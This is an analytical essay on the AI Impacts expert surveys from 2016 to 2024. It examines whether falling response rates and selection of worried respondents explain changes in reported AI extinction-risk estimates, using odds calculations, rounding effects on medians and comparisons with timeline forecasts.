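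The 2023 payment pilot offers a test of bulk sending. The paid pilot group and the main group received the same offer and nearly the same reminders, but the pilot invitations went out in a small batch and the main invitations in a very large one. If the pilot group responded at a clearly higher rate, spam filters become a strong possible explanation for the low response rate in 2023, and possibly in 2024. The pilot group got one more reminder and four more days to respond, so the fair comparison is between responses that arrived before the first reminder, which went out two days after each invitation.

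AI Impacts could also compare the share of people who answered within two days of the first invitation in 2022, 2023 and 2024, since survey software normally stores the time of each response. Reminders can't affect that share. If it was about the same in 2023 and 2024, people were as ready to answer as before, and the difference comes from what AI Impacts did afterwards. If it was already a quarter lower in 2024, the number of reminders is irrelevant, and the remaining possible causes are fatigue, the December dates and the quality of the addresses.

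## Whether reported risk changed as the response rate fell

A falling response rate distorts the risk figures only if worried and unworried researchers stop answering at different rates. The published medians for the worst outcomes stayed the same between 2016 and 2023, while the response rate fell from 21% to 15%. In 2024 the response rate fell to 10% and the median on the general extinction question doubled. But the medians don't show a change that happened between 2022 and 2023, and they overstate the one in 2024.

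### The answers by wave

For the extremely-bad-outcome question, the 2016 median comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, and the later figures come from Grace and colleagues.

| Wave | Response rate | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 21% | – | 5% | – | – |
| 2022 | 17% | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| 2023 | 15% | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The press accounts of the 2024 wave don't cover this question. They report on the extinction question:

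| Wave | Response rate | Wording | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17% | General | 149 | 5% | – | – |
| 2022 | 17% | Control | 162 | 10% | – | – |
| 2023 | 15% | General | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| 2023 | 15% | Control | 661 | 10% | – | 51% |
| 2023 | 15% | 100-year | 655 | 5% | – | 41% |
| 2023 | 15% | All three | 2,637 | 5% | – | 46.5% |
| 2024 | 10% | General | – | 10% | 18.3% | at least 50% |
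| 2024 | 10% | All three | 1,489 | 10% | 18.2% | 51% |

The 46.5% for all three wordings in 2023 is the average of the three shares, weighted by the number of answers. The "at least 50%" for 2024 follows from the median of 10%, which means that at least half the respondents gave 10% or more. The pooled 2024 median comes from SMARTmania, and the other 2024 figures come from Portfolio.

Grace and colleagues describe the 2023 shares in one place as people who gave a "greater than 10%" chance and in their abstract as people who gave at least 10%. The abstract must be right, because the median on the control wording was exactly 10%, and it would have been higher if 51% had answered above 10%.

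Going by the medians alone, reported risk did not change as the response rate fell from 21% in 2016 to 15%. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace cites the unchanged median as evidence against selection bias. The 2019 GovAI survey is a partial exception. Its median on a near-identical question about extremely bad outcomes was 2%, though its looser definition of HLMI may explain the lower figure.

### The fall between 2022 and 2023

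Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The mean probability fell from 14% to 9%, and the median was 5% in both years. With this many answers, chance would rarely change the share by more than about 4.5 points, so the 2023 respondents did answer differently.

If the lower response rate had made the respondents a more worried group, the share should have risen. It fell, but at least two explanations for the fall don't require anyone to have become less worried.

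The fall from 2022 to 2023 in the share of respondents giving 10% or more may partly reflect how many people left the 2022 survey early. All respondents were supposed to get this question, but only 559 of the 738 in 2022 (76%) answered it, compared with 97% in 2023. The other 179 had already left. If all of them would have given less than 10%, the 2022 share would have been 36% of all respondents. The 2023 share, calculated the same way, would be 37%, so the whole fall would disappear. That is the extreme case, and there is no evidence that the people who left were so unconcerned. If a fifth of them would have given 10% or more, the 2022 share would have been 41%, and most of the fall would still disappear.

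Payment is the other possible explanation. A $50 reward gives people with no particular opinion about AI's future a reason to answer, and they probably assign lower probabilities to extreme outcomes, good or bad. The mean probability of extremely good outcomes also fell slightly between the two waves, which is consistent with this explanation. The added venues are a weaker explanation, since Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the old and new venues had similar opinions.

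Both explanations imply that the 2022 respondents were the less representative group, even though the published response rate was higher that year.

### Why the move from 5% to 10% overstates the change

People asked for a probability usually give a round number such as 1%, 5%, 10% or 20%. The median is the middle answer, so it can stay at 5% for a long time and then jump to 10%.

The median answer to the extremely-bad-outcome question in 2023 could have stayed at about 5% even if many respondents had given higher answers. On that question, 58% of respondents gave at least 5% and 38% gave at least 10%. Out of every 1,000 respondents, then, 420 gave less than 5%, 200 gave about 5%, and 380 gave 10% or more. The median falls in the middle group, and nearly 120 people in that group could have raised their answers to 10% before the median moved from about 5% to 10%.

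In 2023, 47% of respondents gave an answer of 10% or more to the general extinction question. That was close enough to half that a rise of three points took the median from 5% to 10%. Across all three wordings, the share answering 10% or more rose from 46.5% the year before to 51%.

The same jump appears within the 2023 wave. The median was 10% for the control wording and 5% for the general wording, although the shares answering 10% or more were 51% and 47%. Chance could produce that four-point gap between groups of 661 and 1,321 people. The control wording is also narrower, so its median should be lower if anything. These medians don't show that researchers think loss of control is twice as dangerous as AI in general. A doubling from one year to the next that comes from a similar difference in the shares deserves the same caution.

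The mean varies less from sample to sample because every answer counts towards it. On the general wording, it rose by about 2 points, from 16.2% to 18.3%. If individual answers have a standard deviation of around 23 points, which is a guess from the shape of the distribution, chance could produce a difference of about 2 points between the two years, so the rise is on the border of what chance can explain. The rise in the pooled share is better established because it uses all the answers. Its 95% range is about 1 to 8 points.

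### How much selection the 2024 rise would need

Even if researchers' opinions did not change between October 2023 and December 2024, the share giving at least 10% could have risen if concerned researchers kept answering while others stopped. We can calculate how strong this effect would have to be to explain the rise.

Call someone "concerned" if they would give at least 10%. Write *p* for the concerned share of everyone invited, *a* for the response rate among the concerned, and *b* for the response rate among the others. The odds among respondents, meaning the number of concerned respondents divided by the number of other respondents, are:

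odds = (*p* × *a*) / ((1 − *p*) × *b*)

If *p* is the same in two waves, it cancels when the later odds are divided by the earlier odds:

later odds / earlier odds = (later *a* / *b*) / (earlier *a* / *b*)

So the ratio of the odds is the factor by which concerned people must have become more likely to answer, relative to everyone else. In a hypothetical case where the share rises from 44% to 51%, the odds rise from 0.79 to 1.04, a factor of about 1.3.

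The real shares for the same three wordings are 46.5% and 51%. The odds rise from 0.87 to 1.04, a factor of 1.2, or between 1.05 and 1.35 allowing for chance. This assumes that AI Impacts divided respondents among the wordings in about the same proportions in both years.

A factor of 1.2 is small. If 13.8% of both groups answered in 2023, the overall rate across all addresses, then the answers observed in 2024 would require response rates of 11.3% among concerned researchers and 9.4% among the others. The overall rate in 2024 was 10.3%. Concerned researchers would have become 18% less likely to answer, and the others 32% less likely. Any of the proposed causes of the decline could plausibly affect the two groups that unequally. For example, someone who is tired of a survey will probably put up with it longer if the subject worries them.

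The result holds even if the two groups weren't equally likely to answer in 2023. If concerned people had already been twice as likely to answer that year, the true concerned share would have been about 30%, and they would have had to be 2.4 times as likely in 2024, which is the same 1.2-fold increase.

AI Impacts removed wrongly invited people from the 2024 answers but analysed every response in 2023, which complicates the comparison. If 23% of the 2023 answers also came from such people, and only 31% of those people gave a risk of at least 10%, removing them would have put the 2023 share at 51%, the same as in 2024.

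### Applying the test to other answers

The same calculation works for any question that AI Impacts repeated, and the results differ a good deal.

| Answer | Earlier wave | Later wave | Factor needed if opinions stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society should prioritise AI safety research more | 49% (2016) | 68% (2022) | 2.2 |
| At least 10% on extremely bad outcomes | 48% (2022) | 38% (2023) | 0.66 |
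| At least 10% on extinction, all wordings | 46.5% (2023) | 51% (2024) | 1.2 |
| Society should prioritise AI safety research more | 70% (2023) | 72% (2024) | 1.1 |
| Substantial or extreme concern about false information | 86% (2023) | 83% (2024) | 0.8 |
| Most optimistic if AI progress were slower | 35% (2023) | 34% (2024) | 0.96 |
| Most optimistic if AI progress were much slower | 5% (2023) | 9% (2024) | 1.9 |

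The rise in support for AI safety research between 2016 and 2022 is the hardest change to explain by selection. For selection to account for it, supporters' response rate relative to other researchers' would have had to more than double, while the overall rate fell only from 21% to 17%. Researchers' opinions very probably changed over that period.

If the 2024 survey had drawn a larger share of people who worry about AI in general, concern about misinformation should have risen too, but it fell by three points. Concern about AI manipulating public opinion fell from 79% to 77%. For three other dangers (engineered viruses and similar tools in the wrong hands, authoritarian control, and inequality), the share of respondents reporting substantial or extreme concern was between 71% and 73% in 2023 and between 69% and 72% in 2024. These differences are small enough to be chance, but none of them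 is an increase. If selection produced the rise in reported extinction risk, it must have favoured people who worry about catastrophe in particular.

The growth in the group that would prefer much slower progress fits that possibility, since people with such a firm view are the most likely to make time for the survey. If the four extra points were all people who responded because of their views, and all of them gave extinction at least a 10% chance, the pooled share giving at least 10% would be 49% without them instead of 51%, and they would account for nearly half of the rise since 2023. But the total share preferring any slower pace hardly changed, so researchers who used to prefer somewhat slower progress may now prefer much slower progress. Portfolio's three shares for 2024 add up to 97%, so gaps of two or three points on this question mean little.

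### The argument that worry hardly affects who answers

Grace's FAQ contains the fullest case that concern about AI risk had little effect on who responded. Nearly all of that case is about whether a figure such as 5% or 10% describes the whole field in a given year. Much less of it is about whether that effect changed between waves. A survey can badly misstate the level of risk and still show the trend correctly, as long as its bias stays the same.

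Her first argument is that the invitation doesn't mention risk, although it names AI Impacts and links to earlier surveys. To see whether recognising the organisers mattered, she checked groups that ought to differ in how well they know AI Impacts, such as people with first degrees from the United States, Europe and Asia, or people in industry and academia. The median reported risk was at least 5% in every group.

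The vague invitation is less reassuring for the change between 2023 and 2024. Grace points out that when AI Impacts went from two venues to six in 2023, a smaller share of recipients might have seen the survey before, and the answers on extinction stayed similar. In 2024, many recipients had received the previous invitation and could remember or look up the subject it left out. If knowing the subject attracts worried researchers or puts off sceptical ones, this effect should have been stronger in 2024 than in any earlier wave.

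The second argument, from Grace, is that if sceptics avoided the survey because they expected questions about extinction, others should have quit when they met those questions, and almost nobody did. Half of the 2023 respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation, before the survey mentioned extinction at all. This is reasonable evidence, but only about people who had started answering. Someone who dislikes the whole subject may never get that far, and someone who has already spent ten minutes on the survey has $50 to gain by finishing. The drop-out figures are more useful for explaining the change between waves. The share of respondents who answered an extinction question barely changed between 2023 and 2024, so drop-outs can't have caused the latest rise. They may well have caused much of the fall between 2022 and 2023.

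Grace also argues that there are too few AI safety researchers to matter. When asked how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, 10.3% of the 2023 respondents chose "a great deal", which the survey described as a particular interest of theirs. Grace treats this as a rough ceiling on the share of safety researchers. In the worst case, where all of them put the risk at 10% or more on the general extinction question, 41% of the other respondents would have done the same, compared with 47% of all respondents. The 2024 rise is harder to explain this way, because the group would have had to grow from about 10% to about 18% of respondents, again with all of them answering 10% or more.

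Her best-known argument is about respondents at the other end of the same scale, who had thought "a little" or "very little" about smarter-than-human machines. Their median answer to the extinction question was 5%, the same as the whole sample's. People who had thought so little about the topic are unlikely to have answered a 15-minute survey because of it, so the 5% doesn't come from enthusiasts.

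That conclusion holds for enthusiasts, but it has two gaps. First, because answers bunch at 5%, two groups can have the same median and quite different shares at 10% or more. Grace acknowledges that people who had thought a lot gave "similar and somewhat higher numbers". Second, comparing subgroups of respondents can't show what people who refused think. If researchers who find the topic silly delete the e-mail, they are missing from every subgroup, including the one that has thought little. The argument also uses a single wave, so it covers only the level of reported risk. The same breakdown for 2024 would help explain the change. If the answers of people who had thought little about the subject also rose by four or five points, an influx of enthusiasts could not be the reason.

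Differences in who responds can also lower the reported risk. Grace notes that people who studied in Asia were less likely to answer and gave higher median estimates of extinction risk. A sample that included them in proportion to their numbers would therefore show more risk.

### How large an effect the critics need

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has doubted that concern about AI could make people three times as likely to answer the survey. If concerned researchers had been three times as likely as others to answer in 2023, the 47% of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance on the general extinction question would correspond to about 23% of everyone invited. That would be a large distortion, but nearly a quarter of researchers would still hold an estimate that most people would find alarming.

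A threefold effect seems unlikely for a survey that most recipients knew only as a study of AI progress, but a much smaller one would be enough for the critics' argument. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. If people with that view were 1.4 times as likely to answer as the rest, the true median would be below 5%. Response rates already differ by this much for traits that Grace and colleagues could look up, such as working in industry. A factor of 1.4 would be a modest version of the bias that lilly, the forum critic, suspected.

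Christiano's doubt is a reason to trust the broad finding that many researchers see a serious risk, but a much weaker reason to trust the exact median. It doesn't rule out nonresponse as the explanation for the 2024 rise, since a change in relative willingness to respond of only 1.2 could produce it.

A separate criticism concerns how people report small probabilities. In the FAQ, Grace discusses a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which one group saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and then answered in the form "1 in X". The group's estimates of extinction risk were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those given in response to the ordinary question. Grace replies that she knows of only one such result, and that a person who means a tiny fraction of a percent would more naturally type 0% or 1% than 5%. ESPAI has kept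 its format and nearly all its wording, so any resulting bias should affect every wave about equally. It could make the 10% estimate inaccurate, but it has little bearing on whether that estimate is a change from earlier waves.

### Whether researchers changed their minds

The alternative to selection is that researchers became more worried. They had reasons to. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the second wave and the third. Grace and colleagues also mention two widely signed public letters about AI safety and the first moves by governments to regulate AI in the same period. Over the four waves, the respondents' date for a 50% chance of HLMI came much closer:

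| Wave | Response rate | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 21% | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 17% | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 15% | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 10% | 2042 | 18 |

(Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 wave.) Respondents' forecast for the automation of every occupation also moved earlier, from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024.

If researchers expect HLMI in 18 years instead of 24, they could reasonably see more danger, because there is less time to make the machines safe. Answers to the extinction question should also depend more on the expected date than answers to the extremely-bad-outcome question. Someone who thinks HLMI may never arrive will give a lower estimate of extinction, but for the extremely-bad-outcome question they have to assume that it arrives.

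The timing only partly fits the explanation that earlier HLMI dates raise reported risk. The effect should have been strongest between 2022 and 2023, when the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier, its largest shift. But over those 14 months the medians on the extinction question did not change, and the share of respondents giving at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes fell by 10 percentage points. The effect may have been hidden because payment and fewer drop-outs brought in less worried people at the same time. Researchers may also take longer to change their minds about how dangerous AI is than about how fast it is advancing.

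The HLMI dates can't confirm that opinion moved either, because they come from the same respondents. Researchers who expect fast progress may find a survey on the future of AI more interesting. If they kept responding while others stopped, the forecast would move earlier even if no one had changed their mind. This seems unlikely to explain the 13-year shift from 2022 to 2023, since the response rate fell by only two points and the forecasts for most individual tasks also moved earlier. It is a more plausible explanation for the five-year shift from 2023 to 2024, when the response rate fell much more.

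Either of two small changes could therefore explain the 2024 rise. About one researcher in 22 may have raised their estimate from below 10% to 10% or more, or concerned researchers may have become a fifth more likely to answer relative to the others. The most natural reading is a mixture of the two. The researchers gave their answers in December 2024, so the incidents and warnings widely reported in 2026 can't have influenced them.

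### Why four waves can't show a correlation

Four waves are too few to establish a trend between reported risk and the response rate. If the two were unrelated, there would still be a 2 in 24 chance, or about 8%, that the four waves would line up in perfect order, with one rising steadily as the other fell or both falling together. Researchers usually ask for less than 5% before they take a pattern seriously, so even a flawless trend across four waves would not meet that standard.

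No single question has four usable data points. The three published medians for the extremely-bad-outcome question are all 5%, so no correlation can be calculated. The share of respondents who answered 10% or more is available for two waves on that question and two on the pooled extinction question, and a line through two points always fits perfectly. The two lines also slope in opposite directions, because reported risk fell with the response rate from 2022 to 2023 but rose as the rate fell from 2023 to 2024.

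More waves would be less useful if the response rate kept falling. The rate has so far fallen over time, so anything that grew over the same years, such as the abilities of AI systems or publicity about their dangers, would correlate with the answers just as well. A wave with a higher response rate than the last, perhaps because AI Impacts paid participants more or invited fewer people, would be more informative than several more waves with falling rates.
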